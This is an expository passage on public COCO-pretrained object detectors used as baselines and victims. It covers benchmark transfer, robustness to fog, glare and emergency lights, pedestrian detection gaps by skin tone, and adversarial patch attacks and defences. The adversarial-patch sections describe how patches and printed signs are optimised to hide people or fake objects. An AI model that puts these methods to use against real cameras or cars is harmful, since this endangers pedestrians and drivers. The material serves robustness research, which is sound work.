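These are nine of the 18 detectors that appear in both sets of results. Across all 18, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.93. COCO rank is therefore a good guide to rank on these 100 datasets. The correlation may slightly overstate how well COCO rank predicts rank elsewhere, because many of the 18 are larger and smaller versions of the same design, and larger versions tend to score higher on any dataset.

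COCO scores were less reliable for choosing between designs. The medium YOLOv11 beats the nano version of D-FINE by 5.6 points on COCO but loses to it by 1.2 on Roboflow100-VL. All six YOLO models score below all 12 other models on Roboflow100-VL, though several beat some of those models on COCO. D-FINE, which its developers tuned on COCO's validation images, leads its predecessor RT-DETR by six points on COCO and by one on Roboflow100-VL, as measured by the usual AP. Robinson and colleagues state that D-FINE does worse than RT-DETR on Roboflow100-VL, but their table shows this only at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and only by 0.2 points.

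The scores by object size show a much larger reversal, which is hard to explain. On small objects in COCO, the medium YOLOv11 scores 29.1 and the smallest LW-DETR, another public detector, scores 22.7. On small objects in Roboflow100-VL, they score 7.3 and 31.2, although their overall scores differ by only 0.1. This may be due as much to how the scores were averaged over 100 uneven datasets as to the detectors themselves.

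*Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025), a study from outside Roboflow, compares seven established detectors on COCO and four more specialised datasets. Their absolute scores were higher on retail products than on COCO, especially when the pictures came from a controlled environment, and lower on vehicles, where the classes resemble one another and the backgrounds are complex. A COCO score of 50 therefore doesn't predict a score of 50 in a shop or on a road, even for a company that trains the same design on its own images.

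### What a fine-tuned model keeps of its parent

A detector's early and middle layers, called the backbone, extract visual features, and its last layers, called the head, turn these features into boxes and classes. Fine-tuning may change both. If it leaves the backbone mostly intact, we have more reason to expect the new model to share the pretrained model's weaknesses. Two recent experiments measured how much of the pretrained model's ability remains after fine-tuning, and their results support different conclusions.

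*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a YOLOv8 model to distinguish kinds of fruit. Accuracy on fruit rose as the researchers let more layers change during training. They then attached the original COCO head next to the new fruit head and tested the combined model on COCO. Its AP was 36.7 with the backbone frozen and did not measurably drop even when training had changed much of the backbone. The new features were evidently still close enough to the old ones for the old head to use.

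*Losing the name before the box* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a detector for a new task causes large losses in recall on objects outside that task's classes. After fine-tuning for one narrow task, average recall on such objects in COCO fell by 11.8 points for Faster R-CNN and 13.0 for YOLOX. For a second task, further from COCO's everyday scenes, both lost about 21 points. The researchers repeated their main measurement on PASCAL VOC and Open Images and found a loss in all 96 comparisons.

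The saved COCO head may explain much of the disagreement. A company that fine-tunes a detector for its own classes normally discards the old head, so its product will often be closer to the second experiment. But a large loss of recall doesn't show that the backbone has changed equally, because the new head may ignore objects that its training treated as background. Both experiments show how far a fine-tuned model departs from its parent on ordinary images. Neither includes an attack, and a patch might still fool both models.

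A weakness deliberately planted in a detector can survive retraining. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US street signs to make errors when a particular sticker was present. After they retrained it for another task, the sticker still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. A company that downloads weights from an untrustworthy source therefore cannot count on fine-tuning to remove such a weakness. But adversarial patches exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, and these may not be equally persistent.

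*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Bolun Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested for weaknesses that nobody planted by attacking fine-tuned image classifiers using knowledge of the public models they were built from. The attacks worked best when most of the public model's layers had been kept frozen, and much less well when fine-tuning had changed all of them. If detectors behave the same way, a product whose developers retrained only the head is more exposed to attacks computed on the public model than one whose developers retrained the whole network. A buyer usually cannot find out which the developers did.

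## Pretrained detectors as fixed baselines under weather, noise and glare

A public detector is useful as a fixed baseline for studying accidental failure. Researchers run it on ordinary test images and on images with fog, noise or glare, then compare the two scores. Its weights stay the same between runs, so any drop in score comes from the images.

The result holds for anyone who runs the same weights on similar images, such as a homeowner with one of Frigate's default models. Applying it to a car with a private model requires premise A, that the public detector is a fair stand-in for the private one, and premise D, that the detector's errors make the car act wrongly.

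### Absolute and relative loss

Researchers report the loss of AP either in points or as a share of the clean score, which is the score on unaltered images. The two measures can rank detectors differently, as these two invented ones show:

| Detector | Clean AP | AP in fog | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 42 | 18 points | 30% |
| Q | 30 | 18 | 12 points | 40% |

Q loses fewer points, but P loses a smaller share of its score. P also scores much higher in fog, which is what matters for driving in fog. A loss figure means little without the remaining score, because a third detector that scored 20 on clean images and 18 in fog would lose less than both P and Q on either measure, yet do no better in fog than Q.

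### Artificial corruptions

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, introduced the corruption benchmark that later studies of detectors build on. They took 15 image corruptions from a similar test for image classifiers, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, and adapted them to pictures of any size. A program applies each corruption at five strengths to the test images of PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. Each detector thus gets 75 scores per benchmark, and their average is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). Dividing it by the clean score gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

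rPC = mPC / clean AP

An rPC of 50% means a relative loss of 50%. The researchers downloaded their COCO detectors from the public collection of MMDetection, OpenMMLab's toolbox. The table shows five of the nine, with the absolute loss worked out from their figures:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
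| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Corruption lowers the scores of RetinaNet and Hybrid Task Cascade by almost the same number of points, but RetinaNet keeps half its clean score and Hybrid Task Cascade nearly two thirds. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions other than blur lowered Faster R-CNN's score by roughly the same number of points whichever backbone it had, so a stronger backbone raised the share of the clean score it kept (rPC). More elaborate heads, like Cascade R-CNN's, raised the clean score but left rPC at about 50%.

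The loss also depends on the benchmark. Faster R-CNN, trained separately on each one, kept 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and only 33% on Cityscapes, where many objects are small. PASCAL VOC's looser overlap rule may explain part of the difference.

How much a corruption changes an image doesn't reliably predict how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness changes alter pixels across the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels and has a drastic effect. Even a standard measure of perceived image quality correlated only weakly with the detector's relative performance, so an engineer can't judge by looking at an image how well a detector will perform on it.

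*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extends the method to 61 detectors on COCO and 25 corruptions. Ten of the corruptions use estimated depth, so that simulated fog, for example, thickens with distance. The study's main measure is a detector's lowest AP under any corruption at the middle strength, because an average can hide a complete failure under one corruption.

By this measure, every detector did very badly. Under most corruptions the detectors still scored reasonably well, though far below their scores on clean images, but under a few, including simulated fog and two kinds of motion blur, they failed almost completely. Fog and motion blur are common for a car's camera, but the test doesn't establish how often a real camera produces images as bad as the simulated ones.

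Detectors with higher clean scores also tended to have higher worst-case scores. Detectors with transformer backbones were generally more robust than those with older convolutional backbones, although one modern convolutional design came close. Parameter count mattered less and correlated only moderately with robustness.

### Photographs of unfamiliar scenes

For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected images from the internet instead of using artificial effects. They searched for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and gathered 6,782 images containing COCO's 80 classes, with 26,624 labelled boxes. One of the six groups of images shows objects in rain, snow or fog. The others show paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade objects such as toys and origami. The researchers tested more than 100 detectors, many with their developers' published weights.

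| Detector | COCO | Weather | Painting | Handmade | Cartoon | Tattoo | Sketch | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 35.9 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 24.9 |

The standard Faster R-CNN loses about 56% of its score overall. Much of that loss comes from sketches, tattoos and cartoons, which a detector in a car or security camera rarely has to handle. On the weather images alone, the loss is about a third. Weather may not account for all of that loss, because the images show different scenes from COCO's and their objects may be harder to detect for other reasons.

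A detector with a higher COCO score usually does better on COCO-O too, so Mao and colleagues also measured whether it does better than that score would predict. They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and found that each point on COCO went with 0.45 points on COCO-O. They define effective robustness as the difference between a detector's actual score and this prediction:

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

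DETR, which uses a transformer to predict all its boxes at once, should score 0.45 × 42.0 = 18.9 but scores 17.1, an effective robustness of −1.8. Mao and colleagues conclude that this design is more vulnerable to unfamiliar images than traditional detectors, but their table gives little support for applying that conclusion to outdoor cameras. On the weather images, DETR beats the standard Faster R-CNN by 4.9 points and keeps 71% of its clean score, compared with 67% for Faster R-CNN. It falls behind on sketches, cartoons and handmade objects.

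Mao and colleagues found, as the two corruption studies did, that the choice of backbone matters a great deal. This complicates premise A, because two of the detectors in the table are called Faster R-CNN, yet one loses 33% of its score in bad weather and the other 17%. Someone who knows only that a product contains Faster R-CNN cannot tell which figure is closer to that product's loss. Detectors pretrained on very large collections of images and text did much better on COCO-O than older designs, so the older detectors' results may overstate the losses of a product built on a recent model.

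### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

Artificial corruptions are popular because they cost little and the original images' labels still apply. They also let a detector be tested on the same photograph with and without fog, so differences between scenes don't affect the comparison. Mao and colleagues object that artificial corruptions cannot easily change an object's shape or pose and may add artefacts that no camera would produce.

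Michaelis and colleagues looked for a connection with real conditions in BDD100K, whose driving footage has labels for weather and time of day. They trained Faster R-CNN on images taken in clear weather and tested it in rain and snow, then trained it on daytime images and tested it at night. These detectors were not unmodified COCO models, but the comparison works in the same way:

| Change in conditions | AP before | AP after | Relative loss |
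|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to rainy | 27.8 | 27.6 | 0.7% |
| Clear to snowy | 27.8 | 23.6 | 15.1% |
| Day to night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 28.3% |

All three losses are far smaller than those of the same architecture under artificial corruption, which were 50% on COCO and 67% on Cityscapes. Darkness had the largest effect. Rain appears to have had almost none, but many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road.

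Detectors lose more accuracy in denser fog, so a percentage for performance in fog is informative only if the visibility is also given. On Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog added, Faster R-CNN lost 17% of its score in the thinnest fog, 31% in the middle setting and 49% in the thickest.

Michaelis and colleagues base their case for a connection mainly on a training method. They repainted the training images in the styles of various artists and trained on both the originals and the repainted copies. The method raised mPC on COCO from 18.2 to 20.4. It also helped in real conditions, by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night.

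Training on the repainted images alone gave less consistent results. It raised the rPC on COCO from 50% to 66%, but the share of the score retained in the day-to-night test fell slightly, from 71.7% to 70.0%. The mPC on COCO also fell, from 18.2 to 14.1, because the detector was much worse on clean images. An improvement measured on artificial corruptions can therefore carry over to real roads, but a higher rPC doesn't guarantee that it will.

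*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* makes a stronger claim, that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. Its evidence comes from semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Models trained on Cityscapes that did well on average under the 15 older corruptions also did well on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores under artificial fog alone correlated only weakly with scores on ACDC. The detection half of the study includes no real bad-weather images, so the study does not test the claim for detectors.

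A correlation of this kind helps to choose between models, since the model that performs best under artificial corruption will probably be among the better ones outdoors. But it doesn't show how much performance will drop, so an engineer still needs footage from a camera in fog to estimate how many pedestrians that camera will miss in November fog.

### Emergency lights and commercial cameras

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) recorded footage with commercial driver-assistance cameras. They did the study because Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 recorded crashes. They suspected that flashing lights cause lens flare, the streaks and haze that a bright light produces inside a lens, and that the flare makes detectors stop detecting the vehicle.

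The study used the front cameras of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer, along with five off-the-shelf devices that warn drivers of hazards such as drifting out of their lane. Unlike the cameras, the detectors were not commercial products. They were YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, all pretrained on COCO.

In the main test, the Tesla's camera filmed a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights for 30 seconds. During the first half, with the lights off, the detectors' confidence in the car stayed above 0.9. Once the lights were on, it fluctuated, at times dropping below 0.4 for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and to 0.03 in one frame for SSD. Confidence also fell below 0.4 in recordings from the other cameras. Average precision (AP) depends only on how detections rank, so it could easily fail to reflect such drops.

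Feldman and colleagues provide good evidence that the lights caused the fluctuation. In footage of a blue light from one of the off-the-shelf devices, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured. The effect was strongest in the dark, and it depended on the lamp. Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9 with the blue light, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with the red and blue lights.

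The researchers also added three public tracking programs to Faster R-CNN, and none compensated for the missed detections. This is plausible because the lights cycle slowly. One cycle lasts about 18 frames at the test camera's rate of 24 frames per second. A detector that missed the car for a third of each cycle would miss six frames in a row, enough for a tracker with the Apollo setting described earlier to drop the car. But a commercial system may use a different tracker, and no car in the experiment had to brake.

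The paper's own attempt at a remedy shows how much the result could change in a product. Feldman and colleagues fine-tuned three of the detector designs on 100,000 driving images, adding artificial flashes to those taken at night. They then tested the detectors on real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube:

| Detector | Detections with confidence above 0.5, COCO weights | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with a filter that removes flare |
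|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 89% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| SSD | 47% | 27% | 56% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the weakness to emergency vehicle lights in two detectors and made the third worse. A carmaker's detector may be barely affected by the lights if it was trained on plenty of night footage with emergency vehicles, but otherwise it may be as vulnerable as the public models, or more so. Four different designs showed the effect, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture. However, all four were trained on COCO, and a shortage of night scenes with emergency vehicles in that dataset may be part of the cause.

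Feldman and colleagues say they had no access to Tesla's detector and warn that "there may be a discrepancy between our findings and the actual technological factors" behind the crashes. They sent their results to the manufacturers and to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights under certain circumstances. Tesla said that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws.

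NHTSA's reply supports the view that some products have trouble with emergency lights, but it doesn't name the products or the cause. Tesla's reply treats the finding as an attack, although the researchers describe it mainly as a safety problem that occurs without an attacker. Neither reply describes how Tesla's own detector responds to such images.

The experiment answers one objection, that a commercial camera might suppress the glare before it could affect a detector, because public detectors lost a car in images recorded by the Tesla's camera. This makes glare a credible contributor to the crashes, especially those at night. The study cannot show that glare caused any of them, because the researchers had neither the crash footage nor the outputs of the cars' detectors. They also note that distracted drivers were a primary cause, and that it is still unexplained why the cars' radar did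 not prevent the collisions.

### Pedestrians by skin tone

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) investigated whether detectors find pedestrians with lighter and darker skin equally well. They divided the pedestrians in BDD100K into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6) using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of how skin reacts to sunlight. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the training images, and the researchers labelled the validation images. They included only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because skin tone was too hard to judge in smaller boxes.

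*ICON^2* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the models in this experiment as two leading two-stage detectors, the family that includes Faster R-CNN. Wilson and colleagues trained each model ten times. Precision was consistently 4 to 10% higher for lighter-skinned pedestrians. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many people from the lighter-skinned group, which may have contributed to it.

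The validation set was small, with 387 people in the lighter group and 100 in the darker one. Wilson and colleagues calculate how far a score for the darker group could be from its true value, at a confidence level of 95%:

margin = √(ln(1/0.05) / 100) ≈ 0.17

This is larger than the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that confirming a gap of 0.05 would take about 12,000 people in the lighter group and 4,000 in the darker one, more than any academic driving dataset they knew of contained. The formula gives a cautious upper limit, and the gap did appear in several models, at many training settings and in the larger training set. The result is therefore suggestive, but one validation set with 100 darker-skinned people is not enough to confirm it.

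Wilson and colleagues extend their finding to traffic, writing that future errors by autonomous vehicles may not be evenly distributed across demographic groups. But they didn't test any carmaker's model. If the gap comes partly from the mix of people in BDD100K, a carmaker's model trained on different footage could have a larger gap, a smaller one or none.

Carmakers keep their models closed, so outsiders have little choice but to test public designs. That is a good reason to do such studies and to ask manufacturers for their own figures by skin tone, but it doesn't make premise A true of any particular car.

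Sudhakar and colleagues later criticised direct comparisons between groups on different grounds. Suppose that a detector scores 60 on large objects and 20 on small ones, regardless of who or what they are. If 70% of the objects in one group are large and only 40% in another, the expected scores are:

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36

The 12-point gap comes entirely from size. Sudhakar and colleagues used this kind of calculation to rank possible explanations for differences in detection between New York City neighbourhoods. Their detector, a Faster R-CNN pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on BDD100K, scored 38.6 on pedestrians in low-income areas and 29.7 in high-income areas. For cars, it scored higher in high-income areas (53.2) than in low-income areas (48.7). The most likely explanation was partial concealment for pedestrians and object size for cars.

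The later test by Sudhakar and colleagues examined income instead of skin tone, so it neither confirms nor refutes the finding by Wilson and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues checked occlusion and time of day, but not every factor that might differ between their two groups. Both studies used research models trained on public driving footage, so neither shows how any carmaker's detector treats different pedestrians.

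## Pretrained detectors as fixed victims in attack studies

Attack studies use public detectors much as the studies of fog and glare do, except that the researchers compute the alteration from the detector itself, looking for a pattern that makes it fail. A detector in this role is a fixed victim. The result of such a white-box attack holds only for the weights that were attacked, and extending it to a car or camera on the market requires all four premises.

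### The standard experiment

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to create a pattern on a piece of cardboard that would hide the person holding it from a surveillance system. Many later studies follow their design. Their victim was YOLOv2 with weights trained on COCO. They tested it on the INRIA person dataset, whose photographs mostly show full-length pedestrians. COCO's images suited them less because the label "person" can apply to just a hand, which leaves no consistent place for a patch.

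The researchers first ran the detector on the photographs to find the people. A program then pasted the current version of the patch onto each person, varied its appearance at random, and ran the detector again. From the resulting scores it worked out how to change the patch's pixels so that the scores would fall, and it repeated this many times. In general terms, the program looked for the patch p that minimises

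average over x and t of [ maxₖ sₖ(x, p, t) ]

where x is a photograph, t is a random variation in how the patch appears, and sₖ is the score of the k-th box. If even the highest score is low, the detector reports nobody. Thys and colleagues added terms that keep the pattern smooth and printable.

YOLOv2 gives each box two scores, one for how likely it is to contain any object (objectness) and one for the class. The researchers computed patches that lowered either score or the product of the two. They also tested a patch of random noise, because covering part of a person might be enough to hide them. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector found these shares of the people:

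| Patch on each person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The objectness patch also gave the lowest AP. Random noise lowered the detector's recall by about 13 points, so the computed pattern accounts for most of the loss. Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer, so the 100% in the first row was guaranteed and doesn't show that YOLOv2 found everybody.

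One of the patches that lowered both the objectness score and the person class score resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 tended to report a teddy bear instead of the person. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to work less well on detectors without a teddy bear class, which would include many products. The patch that lowered only the objectness score doesn't depend on a second class.

They also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well. They concluded that security systems "using similar detectors might be vulnerable", though they had found that their patches did not work well on Faster R-CNN. The main uncertainty in applying their result to a real camera is therefore how similar its detector must be to the one they attacked.

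### From invisible noise to printed signs

The first attacks on modern detectors altered the whole image by amounts too small to see. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced one called Dense Adversary Generation and tested it on four public versions of Faster R-CNN, using the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The attack cut one version's mAP from 69.1 to 5.9. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the same alterations, the mAP was 68.7, so the damage came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

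Adversarial patches followed soon after. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), Liu and colleagues designed a patch that could be placed anywhere in an image and lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to 0.02.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked a Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs. They downloaded the detector, trained on COCO, from the public collection of Google's TensorFlow software and gave the exact file name. They computed one sign to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything except a stop sign. They placed a real stop sign next to each printed one and drove slowly towards them through a parking lot, recording with a phone from the windscreen. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It detected the "person" sign as a stop sign in only one of 405 frames, as a person in 190, and not at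 all in the other 214.

Chen and colleagues doubted that many real systems use an off-the-shelf pretrained detector, and asked why a safety system would need to detect sports balls. They presented their attack as a way to test for a weakness that products might have.

Recent studies usually test several victims. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) compares 11 defences on 11 detectors. *DisPatch* (2025) tests a defence on APRICOT, a set of photographs that each contain one adversarial patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu et al., 2025) trains detectors to resist attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu et al., 2026) develops a new hiding attack. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compares detectors with small vision-language models,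 which take an image and a written request and can answer with the coordinates of a box.

| Study | Victims | Weights | Test images | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 11 detectors, from YOLOv2 to Deformable DETR | listed by architecture | INRIA, COCO | AP for "person" at an overlap of 0.5 |
| *DisPatch* | Faster R-CNN, SSD, RetinaNet | COCO weights from MMDetection | 873 APRICOT images | share of images with a false box on the patch |
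| Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, FCOS, DN-DETR | trained on COCO, some downloaded from MMDetection | INRIA, COCO, synthetic scenes | AP at an overlap of 0.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | seven YOLO models, Faster R-CNN | listed by architecture | INRIA, COCO | mAP against the detector's own clean output |
| Liang and colleagues | six detectors, five vision-language models | listed by version and size | COCO, PASCAL VOC, AdvT-Shirt, Waymo | share of people no longer located |

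Faster R-CNN appears in four of the five studies and INRIA in three. The results are less comparable than this overlap makes them look, because the last column differs across studies.

### Choices that change the success rate

An attack's success rate depends on how success is defined. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites one definition under which a hiding attack succeeds only if it suppresses every box in an image. A patch that hides four of the five people in each photograph has a success rate of 0% by that definition, but 80% if each hidden person counts as a success.

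AP also depends on the share of people who carry a patch. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), each person in the test images has a 50% chance of receiving one. Even a patch that always worked would leave about half of them easy to detect, so AP could not fall to zero.

Chen and colleagues counted a sign as undetected if the detector's confidence was below 0.30, whereas the software's default threshold is 0.50. They described this as a stricter requirement on themselves. They also printed the confidence for every indoor photograph of their signs, so readers can recalculate the results at another threshold.

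Their strongest "person" sign appears in 15 photographs. The detector reported a person in 13 of them, a stop sign in one and nothing in one. In four of the 13, its confidence was between 0.41 and 0.49, so a system with the default threshold would have reported nothing there. The share of photographs in which the detector saw a person is therefore:

at 0.30: 13/15 = 87%

at 0.50: 9/15 = 60%

A fainter version of the sign fooled the detector much less often. It still reported a stop sign in 13 of the 15 photographs, but in two of them its confidence was only 0.33 and 0.42. Raising the threshold to 0.50 removes these two correct detections, and the share of photographs without a detected stop sign rises from 2/15 to 4/15:

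| Sign | What counts as success | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong "person" sign | detector reports a person | 87% | 60% |
| Strong "person" sign | detector reports no stop sign | 93% | 93% |
| Fainter "person" sign | detector reports a person | 13% | 13% |
| Fainter "person" sign | detector reports no stop sign | 13% | 27% |

A higher threshold makes it easier to hide an object and harder to make the detector report a false one. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that made the test stricter for hiding the sign but made their success at imitating a person look better than it would have at the default.

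Liang and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and at 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones, following the usual practice for each family. Objects are easier to hide at the higher threshold, which may account for part of any difference between the two groups. In one attacked image from *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), a detector finds nothing at 0.50 but still reports objects, inaccurately, at 0.25. A hiding attack may therefore succeed less often than its published rate suggests against a security camera whose maker tolerates more false alarms and sets a low threshold.

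*DisPatch* uses APRICOT's definition of a successful attack, which requires a false box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of only 0.1 with the patch. If the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels and the false box is the same size but sits 80 pixels to one side, the two share 2,000 pixels and together cover 18,000, for an IoU of 0.11. This overlap is enough for the attack to count as a success, but it falls below the usual threshold of 0.5.

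A strict rule has the opposite effect on hiding attacks, because a badly placed box then counts as a failure to find the person. Liang and colleagues required an IoU of 0.5 and recorded how the detector failed. On street scenes from Waymo, their patch succeeded against the larger of two Grounding DINO models in 40.2% of cases, but the detector reported no person at all in only 1.4%. In the others it drew a box around the patch or somewhere else. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous than missing ones, since the rest of the system has no sign that anything is wrong. That seems right for a car that steers by the position of the box, but much less so for a burglar alarm that sounds whenever the detector reports a person, which would still have sounded in nearly all the successful attacks.

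Yan and colleagues followed Thys and colleagues in treating the detector's output on clean images as ground truth, which sets the clean mAP at 100%. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) also compares the detector's boxes in attacked video with its boxes in the clean frames. This approach requires no labelling, so researchers can use any footage and avoid the gaps in COCO's labels.

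The drawback is that the result no longer shows the detector's ordinary errors. Suppose a set of photographs shows 100 people, and the detector finds 80 of them without a patch and 20 with it. Measured against human labels, recall falls from 80% to 20%, a loss of 60 points. Measured against the detector's own output, it falls from 100% to 25%, a loss of 75 points. If the detector also mistook a coat on a hook for a person, the coat counts as a person, and an attack that corrects the mistake gets credit for hiding someone.

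Liang and colleagues used a different correction. They kept the human labels but counted only images in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. This excludes people the model missed even without a patch and people a plain patch would have hidden.

Zheng and colleagues fixed all images at 416 by 416 pixels, while Yan and colleagues used 640 by 640. A person who is 300 pixels tall in a photograph 1,280 pixels wide shrinks to about 98 pixels at the smaller size and 150 at the larger, and any patch shrinks in proportion. The studies also differ in their patches and models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of image size. A product may use yet another scale. For instance, both the person and the patch would be larger in Frigate's enlarged crops than in a test on whole frames.

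Two of the Faster R-CNN models attacked in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* share an architecture, but one was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 and the other on the 2007 and 2012 images together. Alterations computed on the first model lowered its mAP from 58.7 to 3.6 and the second model's from 61.1 to 22.2. A paper that names only the architecture therefore omits a detail that can change the mAP under attack about sixfold. Chen and colleagues avoided this by naming the weights file, whereas "YOLOv5" in a list of victims could mean any of several models of different sizes.

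### The same victims in studies of defences

Researchers who propose a defence need an undefended detector for comparison and usually choose one of the same public models. Li and colleagues developed PBCAT, a form of adversarial training, in which a detector learns from images that contain attacks. During training on COCO, PBCAT adds small patches to the objects and faint noise to the whole image, and the detector must still find the objects.

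The table compares a Faster R-CNN trained normally with one trained by this method. The scores are AP for people in INRIA at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (AP50). T-SEA and NatPatch are hiding attacks by other researchers.

| Attack | Undefended | After PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| T-SEA, computed on the undefended model | 31.7 | 90.9 |
| NatPatch, computed on the undefended model | 54.4 | 86.3 |
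| Method of Thys and colleagues, computed separately on each model | 37.3 | 77.6 |

The second and third rows make the defence look better than it is. Li and colleagues computed both patches on the undefended detector, so it faced a white-box attack while the defended detector faced patches made for a different model. These rows show that PBCAT protects against patches computed on the public detector. The last row is the fairer comparison if an attacker has obtained the defended model, and the gain there is 40 points, compared with 59 for T-SEA.

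The undefended model is also a weak baseline for judging what PBCAT adds. An earlier adversarial training method, which used only faint noise, already reached 56.1 in the test in the last row, so about half of the 40 points came with the older method.

How much a defence appears to achieve depends on the victim as well. Li and colleagues repeated the test in the last row on two other designs:

| Detector | Undefended AP50 | AP50 after PBCAT | Gain |
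|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 77.6 | 40.3 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 58.0 | 4.1 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 56.3 | 53.9 |

The method would have looked remarkable if tested only on DN-DETR, but might have been dismissed if tested only on FCOS. Zheng and colleagues found similar differences between detectors with NutNet, the defence with the best average score in their comparison. It raised RetinaNet's AP under hiding attacks from 25.8 to 82.8 but lowered YOLOv7's slightly, from 65.1 to 63.7.

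### The case for a fixed public victim

Public detectors are useful partly because others can repeat the experiment. Anyone can download the file that Chen and colleagues named and test their signs on it, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* also fixes the random numbers that determine where the patches go. But the Faster R-CNN sign failed on Wang and colleagues' own copy, which suggests that an experiment can be repeated only if the paper identifies the weights. Even then, repeating a test on the same file confirms the result only for that file.

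A common victim also lets researchers compare attacks, and results from different groups sometimes agree closely. For the attack of Thys and colleagues against Faster R-CNN on INRIA, Li and colleagues report an AP of 37.3 and Yan and colleagues 39.4. For T-SEA, the figures are 31.7 and 31.2. This agreement may be partly luck, because the two groups defined the correct boxes differently. The ranking of the attacks can also change with the victim. Yan and colleagues found T-SEA stronger than the attack of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, where it left 1.7 mAP instead of 5.7, but weaker on YOLOv4, where it left 23.1 instead of 19.7. Zheng and colleagues complain that studies of defences use inconsistent parameters, attacks and patch positions, which prevents fair comparison even when the victim is the same.

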